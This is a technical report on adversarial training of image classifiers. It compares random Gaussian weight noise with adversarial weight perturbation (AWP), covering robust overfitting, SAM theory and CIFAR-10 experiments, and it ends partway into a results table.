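# Random versus adversarial weight perturbation in adversarial training

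## Adversarial training and two ways to perturb its weights

Adversarial training makes neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, harder to fool. It trains a network on copies of labelled images that an attack has altered, within a small bound, to raise the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The resulting networks withstand attacks far better than networks trained on the original images, but they are much less resistant on new images than on their training images.

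One remedy is to perturb the network's weights as well as its inputs. At each training step, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly, computes the gradient there, and restores the original weights before updating them. A random weight perturbation is noise, usually Gaussian, drawn without regard to the loss. An adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a shift found by gradient ascent, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Finding that direction takes extra computation, which may be unnecessary. If the benefit comes simply from training at slightly shifted weights, random noise of the right size might work as well.

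### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term formally. If a classifier correctly puts an image x in class c, then z is an adversarial example for x when z is a valid image within distance ε of x and the classifier puts it in a different class. Distance is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

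Most experiments on weight perturbation in adversarial training use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attack may change each value by at most 8, which people hardly notice. Undefended networks can fail badly under this sort of attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack (with a larger bound, since digits are easier).

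The same paper put adversarial training into the form that nearly everyone now uses. Write w for the weights, f for the network, ℓ for the loss on one example, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th of n training images and its label. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

The quantity ρ(w) is the robust loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst permitted version of each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack finds. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing ρ. Its conditions don't strictly hold here, because these networks aren't smooth everywhere and the attacks find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues still used this gradient and found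 that the robust loss fell steadily during training.

Their attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts from a random point inside the permitted region around the image and repeats

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(f_w(x'),y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π clips any value more than ε from the original. PGD-k means k such steps. Each step takes one pass, meaning one forward and backward computation through the network on one batch of images, so training with PGD-10 uses ten passes on the attack for each pass that updates the weights. To check whether PGD gets near the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered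 tightly, with no outliers. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because a weak one makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced two of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss it usually maximizes. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow.

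Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. The settings are fixed in advance, so researchers testing their own defence can't tune the attack badly. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 of them it was more than 10% lower. AutoAttack has since become the standard. RobustBench, the leaderboard from which *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models, uses it to score entries and lists 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

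Accuracy figures under PGD and AutoAttack should not be compared directly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which introduced AWP, reports that a large network after plain adversarial training had 56.10% accuracy under PGD-20 but 52.60% under AutoAttack. This 3.5-point gap is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this area report.

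### Robust overfitting

To illustrate the problem they set out to fix, Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). At the end, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalization gap. Ordinary training on clean images leaves a gap of under 10 points.

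Part of that gap opens late in training. In the same run, test robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, and then declined while training robust accuracy kept rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) had described this decline earlier that year and named it robust overfitting. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, test robust accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% at the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and with a smaller bound of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Ordinary training rarely behaves like this, so practitioners were used to training for as long as they could.

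*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild when the attack bound is small and gets worse as the bound increases from 2/255 to 8/255.

One defence that takes little extra computation is to save the network regularly during training and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy. Researchers call this the best checkpoint, as opposed to the last one. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the gains claimed for most newer algorithms. In their tests, neither penalties on large weights nor two kinds of data augmentation clearly beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled data sometimes did better at particular epochs, but its results were erratic.

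Wu and colleagues point out that stopping around epoch 100 gives up much of what further training could fit, because their network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images by then. Early stopping is also the baseline for any other remedy. In their five-run averages under PGD-20, plain adversarial training scored 52.79% at the best checkpoint and 44.44% at the last. A method that raises the last figure to 52% but leaves the best unchanged prevents the overfitting, but saving the best checkpoint would do the same. To add robustness beyond that, a method has to improve the best checkpoint.

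### The two objectives

PGD attacks each image separately, whereas a change to the weights alters the loss on every image at once. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that an attack on the weights, which looks for the worst case over the whole batch, usefully complements the attack on the inputs. They also want the network to sit in a flat region of the loss surface, where the robust loss stays low when the weights move a little, because they observed that flatter networks had smaller robust generalization gaps.

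There are two natural ways to demand a low loss at nearby weights. One can ask for it on average, or in the worst case:

$$\text{random:}\quad \min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)}\big[\rho(w+u)\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \min_{w}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l}\ \rho(w+v)$$

In the random objective, u is Gaussian noise with its scale set by Σ. In the adversarial objective, v can be any change whose part in each layer l is at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. Both objectives keep the input attack, which is part of ρ. They differ for networks that are sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions. Suppose a thousand directions in weight space are harmless and one sharply raises the loss. Gaussian noise is spread across all of them, so the average loss hardly rises, whereas the adversarial objective uses the maximum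 loss, which comes from moving the weights in the harmful direction.

Random and adversarial weight perturbation can also be used in training without attacks on the inputs. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on clean images and describes the average loss under random perturbation as a softer version of the maximum loss. The worst-case method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient after shifting the weights in a direction that increases the loss. Li and colleagues also call this shift "AWP", but this report uses that name only for a shift that raises the robust loss. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists both adversarial and random weight perturbation among the options for configuring adversarial training, without ranking them.

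### Why the size of a perturbation is relative

The effect of a given shift depends on the size of the weights, which is partly arbitrary. Most image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged.

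A toy network with output w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and both weights equal to 1 shows the problem this causes. Rescaling w₁ to 10 and w₂ to 0.1 leaves every output unchanged. Adding 0.1 to w₂ increases the output by 10% in the original network but doubles it in the rescaled one. The rescaled network therefore looks far more fragile under a shift of fixed size, although both networks compute the same function. A shift of 10% of w₂'s own size changes the output by 10% in both.

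Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. The point is even stronger for networks with batch normalization, a common component that brings each layer's outputs to a standard scale. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that the size of a filter (the set of weights that produces one output channel) then does not affect what the network computes, yet small weights still look more sensitive to a fixed shift.

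This means that during training, a network could reduce the effect of fixed-size perturbations just by growing its weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026), which studies noise in analog computing hardware, scales its noise to the weights partly for this reason. Wu and colleagues impose the bound ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ on each layer, also because typical weight sizes differ too much between layers for a single absolute bound to suit them all. They mostly use γ = 0.005, which limits the shift to half a percent of the length of the layer's weight vector, and use 0.01 in some experiments.

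The bound removes the exchange of scale between whole layers but not between individual filters within a layer, so some methods scale the perturbation separately for each filter.

Gaussian noise has no hard bound, but in a large layer its length hardly varies. If each of a layer's d weights receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the length of the noise is very close to σ√d. Noise of relative size γ therefore needs σ = γ‖wₗ‖/√d, which is γ times the typical (root-mean-square) weight in that layer. At γ = 0.005, each weight changes by about half a percent of a typical weight. An AWP perturbation of the same length can concentrate most of the change on the few weights that affect the loss most.

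The conversion is easy to get wrong because papers parametrize their noise differently. In the 2024 paper on random perturbation, Li and colleagues give the noise on each weight a standard deviation of σ times the norm of the whole filter. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, so the noise has a relative size of about √576 × σ = 24σ, or 0.24 when σ = 0.01. Comparing that σ directly with Wu and colleagues' γ = 0.01 would understate the random noise by a factor of 24.

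### One training step of each method

With its default settings, AWP handles a batch of images as follows.

1. Craft the inputs. With the weights at w, run PGD-10 on every image in the batch.
2. Climb once. Compute the gradient gₗ of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights of each layer, and set vₗ = γ‖wₗ‖ · gₗ/‖gₗ‖.
3. Project. If any vₗ is longer than γ‖wₗ‖, shorten it to that length.
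4. Compute the gradient of the loss again, on the same attacked images, at the shifted weights w + v.
5. Restore and update. Subtract v, then move the original weights a step of length η (the learning rate) times that gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\rho_B(w+v),$$

where ρ_B is the loss on the attacked batch. Nothing of v stays in the weights. It affects training only by changing where the algorithm computes the gradient. The projection in the third step is idle under the default settings, since a single ascent step of relative length γ lands exactly on the bound; it does its work only when the ascent takes several steps. Wu and colleagues tried five and ten ascent steps and got almost the same test robust accuracy as with one. "Worst-case" is therefore a generous word for what AWP does in practice. It follows the steepest direction at the starting point, for one step, and nobody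 checks how close that comes to the true maximum.

Random weight perturbation draws noise u, computes the gradient of the robust loss at w + u, subtracts u to restore w, and then updates w with that gradient. It has no ascent step, so it doesn't need the pass that AWP uses to find its perturbation direction.

One random draw per batch is enough to estimate the expectation in the objective because the draws change from batch to batch and training uses many batches. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, there are 391 batches per epoch and about 78,000 in 200 epochs. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, use one draw per batch for this reason, as do Jacobson and colleagues on clean inputs. If the noise scale is fixed, the gradient at a random u is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, so the random method optimizes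 its stated objective with noisy gradients, while AWP optimizes an approximation of its objective.

The remaining choice is which weights to use when attacking the inputs. Read literally, both objectives call for inputs crafted against the perturbed network, because the maximum over inputs sits inside ρ(w + u) or ρ(w + v). This is easy with random noise, which doesn't depend on the images, so Jin and colleagues draw the noise first and then run PGD on the noisy network. AWP can't do the same, because v depends on the attacked images, which would themselves have to depend on v. By default, Wu and colleagues start from v = 0 and so craft the inputs against the clean weights. They also tried repeating the process two or three times, crafting fresh inputs against the shifted network each time, but found little improvement for much more computation.

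That result is reassuring for AWP at its small sizes, but it may not carry over to random noise, which researchers often make much larger. Wu and colleagues insist on attacking each perturbed network afresh when measuring how the robust loss changes around a trained network, because inputs crafted on the original weights severely underestimate the loss after the weights have moved. An experiment that attacks clean weights for one method and noisy weights for the other changes both the type of weight perturbation and the way the attack is crafted.

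### Equal size and best size

"Does the worst-case direction matter?" can mean two things, and an experiment may answer one without touching the other.

Under the first meaning, random noise and AWP have the same size γ, and the comparison is between the robust test accuracies they produce. This strongly favors AWP. On a network trained normally on clean CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found that random noise had to be roughly a hundred times larger than an adversarial shift to raise the training loss by a similar amount. At a γ that suits AWP, noise therefore barely affects the network, and the comparison is close to one between AWP and plain adversarial training. A win for AWP would confirm that gradients find steep directions, which was already known.

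The other meaning compares the methods with each at its own best perturbation size. Noise is easy to enlarge, at least until it stops the network from fitting its training data. If noise at its best size matches AWP at its best size, the worst-case direction achieves with a small shift what noise achieves with a large one, and whoever trains the network can choose the method that needs less compute. If noise falls short at every size, the worst-case direction provides a benefit that noise can't. Wu and colleagues varied the size for both methods and found AWP well ahead, but they ran a single sweep on a single network, so noise that is shaped or scaled differently might do better. A fair test of best against best needs a separate search over sizes for each method, the same attack at evaluation, the same choice of whether the training attack faces clean or perturbed weights, and scores from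 both the best and the last checkpoint.

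## What theory says about random and worst-case directions

Whether large random noise can replace a small adversarial shift depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The slope and curvatures of the loss near those weights give a rough estimate of how much larger the noise has to be. They also show that random and worst-case perturbations can favor different networks, in which case changing the size of the noise does not make it a substitute for the adversarial shift.

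### Slope and curvature

Write L for the loss, g for its gradient at the weights w, and H for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small shift v,

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+g^\top v+\tfrac12\,v^\top H v .$$

The term with g is the slope along v, and the term with H is the curvature. For a network with d weights, H has d perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, belongs to the sharpest direction. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, tr(H), so the average curvature is tr(H)/d.

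Take Gaussian noise u of total length r, which gives each weight a variance of r²/d. The slope term averages to zero because u and −u are equally likely. Each eigenvector adds its eigenvalue times r²/(2d), so the average rise is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+u)]-L(w)\approx\frac{r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2d}.$$

An ascent step of the same length follows the gradient, and the rise is

$$L\Big(w+r\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)-L(w)\approx r\|g\|+\frac{r^2}{2}\,\frac{g^\top Hg}{\|g\|^2}.$$

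For small r, the slope term r‖g‖ dominates unless the gradient is close to zero. AWP takes a separate step in each layer, so its slope term is the sum of γ‖wₗ‖‖gₗ‖ over the layers. At a stationary point, where g = 0, the worst shift of length r lies along the direction of highest curvature and raises the loss by r²λmax/2.

At such a point, noise matches the worst case when it is longer by a factor of

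$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\lambda_{\max}}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}}.$$

If no direction has negative curvature, this factor lies between 1 and √d. It is 1 when the curvature is the same in every direction, so the worst-case direction has no advantage over a random one, and √d when only one direction has any curvature.

### One direction among ten million

The √d comes from the size of a random unit vector's components. Their squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical component is about 1/√d. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, that is roughly 0.0003. A random step is therefore almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, including the gradient and the sharpest direction. It would have to be about 3,300 times as long as an ascent step to move as far along the gradient, and half the time it would move downhill.

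Noise makes up some of this shortfall because it moves a little along every curved direction at once, and the small rises in loss add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has d = 10⁷ weights, zero gradient, and a Hessian with trace 10⁴ and top eigenvalue 500. Its average curvature is 0.001, so the sharpest direction is 500,000 times as curved as the average one. A worst-case shift of length 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01² × 500/2 = 0.025, while random noise of the same length raises it by 0.00000005 on average. The noise must be √500,000, or about 700, times as long to raise the loss by as much as the worst-case shift.

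Li and colleagues measured a factor of roughly a hundred on a normally trained network. By the same formula, its sharpest direction would be about 10,000 times as curved as the average. This assumes that the network is exactly at a stationary point, which trained networks seldom are.

Away from a stationary point, no single factor converts one kind of perturbation into the other, so a ratio measured at one perturbation size may not hold at another. The rise in loss from an ascent step shrinks in proportion to r, while the average rise from noise shrinks in proportion to r². If the illustrative network has a gradient of length 1, an ascent step of length 0.0001 raises the loss by about 0.0001. Noise must be about 0.45 long, some 4,500 times the length of the ascent step, to raise the loss by the same amount on average.

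### Why the robust loss is only roughly quadratic

In adversarial training, L is the robust loss ρ, which contains a maximum over inputs. When the weights change, the worst-case input can change too, and a Hessian computed on a fixed set of attacked images does not account for this.

A linear classifier shows why the Hessian at the original weights cannot predict how the worst-case attack changes when the weights are perturbed. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be wᵀx, so that the classifier is correct when the margin y·wᵀx is positive. The worst attack within ε shifts each input value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which depends on the sign of the corresponding weight. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the |wⱼ|. Suppose a perturbation moves one weight from 0.01 to −0.01. The old attack on that input value now raises the margin by 0.01ε, while a recomputed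 attack lowers it by 0.01ε. The Hessian does not capture this switch because the second derivative of |wⱼ| is zero everywhere except at wⱼ = 0, where it does not exist.

For any network, the loss under the best new attack is at least the loss on the old attacked inputs. Holding those inputs fixed while the weights change can therefore only understate how much the exact robust loss rises, as Wu and colleagues warn. AWP also computes its ascent direction with the inputs fixed, but where Danskin's theorem applies, that direction is still correct to first order.

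The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, so it is less trustworthy for random noise than for AWP. If a linear classifier's weights and the noise are both Gaussian, noise of relative size γ = 1 reverses the sign of a quarter of the weights, and noise of size γ = 0.005 reverses about one in 600. The formulas explain why random noise has to be much larger than AWP's perturbation, but they can't predict what very large noise does to an adversarially trained network.

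### Top eigenvalue or trace

Large networks can usually fit their training data in many ways, so a small perturbation mainly affects which of these solutions training favors. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) analyzed this effect for a smooth loss without input attacks in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*. They assume that the minimizers form a connected surface, along which training can move without raising the loss. As the perturbation size goes to zero, minimizing the average loss over random directions selects the minimizer whose Hessian has the smallest trace, while minimizing the exact worst-case loss selects the one whose Hessian has the smallest top eigenvalue, λmax.

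Random and worst-case perturbations can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has a trace of 10,000 and a top eigenvalue of 500, while network B has a trace of 20,000 and a top eigenvalue of 50. A does better under random noise, and B does better in the worst case. Increasing the random noise widens A's advantage under that noise.

SAM only approximates the worst case, by taking one step along the gradient, as AWP does. Wen and colleagues show that this approximation could have worked badly, because a method that truly minimized the loss after that step would favor a low *smallest* nonzero eigenvalue. It could leave the weights just off the minimum, at a point where the gradient points along the flattest of the curved directions. The ascent step would then barely raise the loss, however sharp the other directions were.

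SAM escapes this because of a second shortcut: it ignores the fact that the ascent direction itself depends on the weights. Write ĝ for the gradient scaled to length 1. With ĝ held fixed, the gradient at the shifted weights is

$$\nabla L(w+r\hat g)\approx g+rH\hat g+\frac{r^2}{2}\nabla\big(\hat g^\top H\hat g\big).$$

The middle term multiplies each component of ĝ by the curvature in that direction. Near a minimum, this term makes the weights oscillate, mostly along the sharpest direction. After many steps the gradient points almost entirely along that direction, so ĝᵀHĝ is close to λmax, and the last term pushes the weights toward a smaller λmax. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM on the full training set first descends to the surface of minimizers and then drifts along it in this way. The drift takes on the order of 1/(ηr²) steps, where η is the learning rate.

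The proof assumes that the loss has four continuous derivatives and a single sharpest direction, and that η and r are very small, with r much smaller than η. ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition, and the robust loss adds more kinks.

The alignment between gradient and sharpest direction is also weaker in practice than in the proof. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, approximated SAM by a continuous random process. On average it behaves as though it minimized

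$$L+r\,\mathbb{E}\|g_B\|+\frac{r^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g_B^\top H_B\,\hat g_B\big],$$

where the subscript B marks quantities computed on one batch of training data. The last term becomes a penalty on λmax only if the batch gradient lines up with the sharpest direction, and in their experiments it often did not. Their remedy, Eigen-SAM, estimates the sharpest direction every so often and adds it to the perturbation. AWP has no such correction, so there is little reason to assume that it mainly reduces λmax.

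The middle term, a penalty on the length of the batch gradient, may matter more. Random noise adds no such term to the average rise in loss, because the slope cancels. The penalty shrinks when a network fits every training example, but Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained network had not done so even after 200 epochs. At AWP's small perturbation sizes, the slope may well account for more of the rise than the curvature does.

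A low λmax is also not clearly valuable in itself. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) varied SAM's radius at two batch sizes. A larger radius lowered λmax at both sizes. Test accuracy rose with small batches, but with large batches it stopped improving and sometimes fell.

### What happens with batches of one

Batch size also matters in the theory. Wen and colleagues prove that when SAM processes one training example at a time, it penalizes the trace of the Hessian, as random noise does.

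Suppose the network has a single output f_k(w) for example k, and the loss on that example, ℓ, is smallest when the output equals the label. By the chain rule, the Hessian for the example is

$$H_k=\ell''\,\nabla f_k\nabla f_k^\top+\ell'\,\nabla^2 f_k .$$

If the network fits the example exactly, ℓ′ = 0 and the second part vanishes. The remaining part has curvature only along ∇f_k, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. Averaging these traces over all examples gives tr(H), the trace for the whole training set. The average worst-case rise is therefore r²tr(H)/2, and the average rise under noise is r²tr(H)/(2d).

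The result holds, but at equal radius SAM's penalty is d times as strong. Both perturbations favor the same minimizers, but random noise must be √d times as long as the worst-case step to have the same effect. Wen and colleagues prove that the SAM algorithm, not only its objective, drifts toward a lower trace. In their four-parameter example with two curved directions, full-batch SAM found the minimizer where the larger curvature was lowest, while SAM with batches of one found the minimizer where the sum of the two curvatures was lowest.

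In theory, the two penalties agree at a noise level that training cannot use, which undermines what looks like the best theoretical argument for replacing the worst-case direction with noise. The noise has to be √d times as large as the worst-case shift, where d is the number of weights. For 11 million weights, √d is about 3,300, so if the whole network is treated as a single layer, a shift of relative size 0.005 corresponds to noise of relative size 16. Noise that large would destroy the network, and the quadratic approximation fails long before that point.

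The assumptions also suit adversarial training poorly. Adversarially trained networks don't fit every example. Cross-entropy with fixed labels keeps falling as predictions become more confident, so it has no minimum at a finite output. With ten classes instead of one output, each image can contribute up to nine curved directions, so its top eigenvalue could be as little as a ninth of its trace.

Practical batches are also larger, typically 128 images. The proof by Wen and colleagues covers only batches of one, and they give a simple example of why. If two training examples have different sharpest directions, no setting of the weights aligns both gradients with them. Their paper leaves the analysis of other batch sizes open. Algebra still gives some bounds on the exact worst case. If each example contributes one curved direction, a batch of 128 has at most 128 of them, so its top eigenvalue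 is at least 1/128 of its trace. On average, it is also at least the top eigenvalue for the full training set. In the illustrative network, the average top eigenvalue of a batch therefore lies between 500 (a pure λmax penalty) and 10,000 (a pure trace penalty).

Later work explains these middle cases differently. According to *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025), SAM on small batches also penalizes how much gradients vary from batch to batch. This variation averages out in large batches, so full-batch SAM loses the penalty, while computing the perturbation on smaller groups of examples strengthens it. That fits the formula from Luo and colleagues. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is the squared length of the full gradient plus a variance that shrinks as the batch grows, so a penalty on batch gradients is partly a penalty on their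 variance. The ascent direction thus contains information about how gradients differ across training examples, which random noise lacks because it is drawn independently of the examples.

### SAM as a relaxation of the expected loss

The comparison so far has relied on small perturbations. *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2022) connects the average and maximum loss over weight perturbations without a Taylor expansion. It starts from Bayesian learning, which trains a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. For a Gaussian with mean m and fixed width σ, the objective for m is the expected loss under random weight noise plus weight decay. SAM's objective has the same form, with a maximum in place of the expectation.

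The derivation goes in three steps.

1. Describe each Gaussian by its mean and its average squares and products (its second moments), and regard the negative expected loss as a function of those quantities.
2. Replace that function, which needn't be convex, by the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. This is its Fenchel biconjugate. With the sign turned round, it is an upper bound on the expected loss.
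3. Work out the biconjugate, which requires a maximum over all Gaussians. A very narrow Gaussian puts nearly all its probability at one point, so the maximum over distributions equals a maximum over points.

The loss term that comes out is

$$\max_{v}\Big\{L(m+v)-\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big\}.$$

This is SAM's maximum with a penalty on long shifts instead of a hard limit r. The two forms share solutions when the penalty's strength is set so that σ² = r/‖∇L(m+v)‖ at the solution. Möllenhoff and Khan conclude that r and σ play the same role, because raising either one smooths the objective and removes narrow minima.

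The proof assumes that the loss is continuous, bounded below, and bounded above by a quadratic function. A deep network's loss can grow faster than that, but the paper notes that the argument can be restricted to a neighborhood of the current weights. The proof also assumes that the worst-case shift uses the whole radius r. It matches stationary points of the two objectives but does not show that both have the same best solution.

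The result equates SAM with a relaxation of the expected loss. This relaxation is an upper bound, and minimizing it can lead to a different network from minimizing the expected loss. The σ in the formula depends on the gradient at SAM's own solution, so it is not the noise level at which random perturbation would perform as well as SAM. Möllenhoff and Khan point out that the third step needs arbitrarily narrow Gaussians, so it fails when the width is fixed, as it usually is in random weight perturbation. The maximum therefore comes from the relaxation, not from the noise. Li and colleagues add that real networks do not attain the biconjugate, and they give this as one reason why random perturbation still performs worse than SAM despite the mathematical link.

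### From the expected loss to the maximum

AWP and SAM were each introduced with a generalization bound as theoretical justification. Such a bound guarantees a limit on the error on new data in terms of quantities measured in training. Both bounds start from random noise. AWP's bound comes from *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) and depends on the expected rise in loss under random perturbation and on how far the trained distribution over weights is from one chosen beforehand. The appendix of *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) has a similar bound for SAM.

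Wen and colleagues observe that this theory, taken literally, supports minimizing the average rise directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, call the later switch from the average to a maximum "post hoc" and point out that it only loosens the bound. Extended to small batches, the bound would rank small-batch SAM below both random noise and full-batch SAM, yet in their experiments on clean images, small-batch SAM was the only one of the three that helped substantially. Luo and colleagues' newer bound is loose in a similar way. It contains the term dσ²λmax/2, which would equal the average rise if every direction were as sharp as the sharpest. In the illustrative network, this term is 500,000 times the actual average rise.

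The step has a further flaw for AWP. Wu and colleagues replace the expected robust loss with the maximum because an average can't exceed a maximum, but this holds only if the maximum is taken over a set that includes the perturbations being averaged. A maximum over shifts of relative size 0.005 does not bound the average under noise of relative size 0.5. Suppose training lowers the illustrative network's λmax from 500 to 5 but leaves its trace at 10⁴. The worst-case rise in loss at radius r falls from 250r² to 2.5r², yet noise at radius 100r still raises the loss by 5r², twice that maximum. Jacobson and colleagues observe the same restriction in their theorem, which bounds test loss under noise only by training loss under larger noise. Shrinking the noise to fit inside AWP's radius makes the inequality valid but the bound useless. With 10⁷ weights, each weight's noise would need a standard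 deviation of about 0.0000016 times the length of the whole weight vector. At that level, the remaining term in Wu and colleagues' bound exceeds 10 for 50,000 training images, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

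## The direct comparison inside adversarial training

The small-shift formulas can't predict how a network trains under noise nearly as large as its own weights, so comparing random and adversarial perturbations requires experiments. Most of the evidence comes from the work that introduced AWP. Wu, Wang and Xia (2020) tested random noise at one size in an early draft of the AWP paper, *Revisiting Loss Landscape for Adversarial Robustness*, and searched over many sizes for the published version.

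### A test at one size

The draft compares three ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, all with inputs from PGD-10. One run updated the weights as usual, one applied AWP with γ = 0.005 before computing the gradient, and one used Gaussian noise in place of AWP. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.36% with plain adversarial training, 46.50% with random noise and 51.19% with AWP. Noise added only 0.14 points, or 14 of the 10,000 test images, and repeated runs of the same method can easily differ by more than that.

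Wu and colleagues also showed why random noise did so little. They took a network at successive points in plain adversarial training, perturbed its weights with either noise or AWP, and measured the robust loss. Noise barely changed the loss, while AWP raised it a great deal, especially late in training, when robust overfitting sets in.

### A search over sizes

The published paper, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, contains the fuller experiment. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. They generated adversarial examples with PGD-10 for training and PGD-20 for testing, both with ε = 8/255.

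They first perturbed a network that had already been through plain adversarial training. Noise of relative size 0.3 or 0.6 barely changed its robust loss. Noise of size 1, which is as long as the weights themselves, raised the loss visibly, but AWP of size 0.005 raised it much more. Noise would therefore have to be more than 200 times as long as the AWP shift to raise the loss by the same amount. That is about twice the factor that Li and colleagues found on a normally trained network, perhaps because the slope of the robust loss stays well above zero.

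Next they trained networks under each kind of perturbation and plotted the robust loss around the resulting weights. For each plot, they picked a random direction, scaled each filter in it to the size of the network's own filter, and moved the weights forward and backward along it, running a new PGD attack at every point. Random noise flattened the curve only at γ = 0.6 and above. At γ = 1, the curve was about as flat as the one AWP produced at γ = 0.005.

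This way of measuring flatness should favor noise, because it shifts the weights in a random direction, as noise does in training. AWP trains against one steep direction per batch, yet it flattened the surface just as well with a shift 200 times shorter. It evidently flattens the surface in more than the few directions it trains against.

The last part of the experiment measured robust accuracy for perturbation sizes γ between 0.0001 and 2. AWP clearly improved test accuracy for γ between 0.001 and 0.01. Random noise gave almost no gain up to γ = 0.3. Starting at γ = 0.6, it flattened the loss surface but lowered test accuracy. Robust accuracy on the training images also fell steeply, so the networks were no longer fitting their training data.

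AWP has the same problem when γ is too large. At 0.02, it gave the flattest surface and the smallest robust generalization gap of the sizes plotted, but lower test accuracy. Unlike random noise in this sweep, though, AWP has a range of sizes at which the surface becomes flatter while the network still fits most of what it fitted before. This difference is the best evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters, because it doesn't depend on giving noise and AWP the same size.

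### How much robustness AWP adds

The size of AWP's advantage depends on the checkpoint. The table gives mean robust accuracy (%) under PGD-20 over five runs of the PreAct ResNet-18. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The ℓ2 bound of 128/255 limits the overall size of the change to an image instead of the largest change to any one value.

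| Dataset and bound | Plain, best | AWP, best | Plain, last | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
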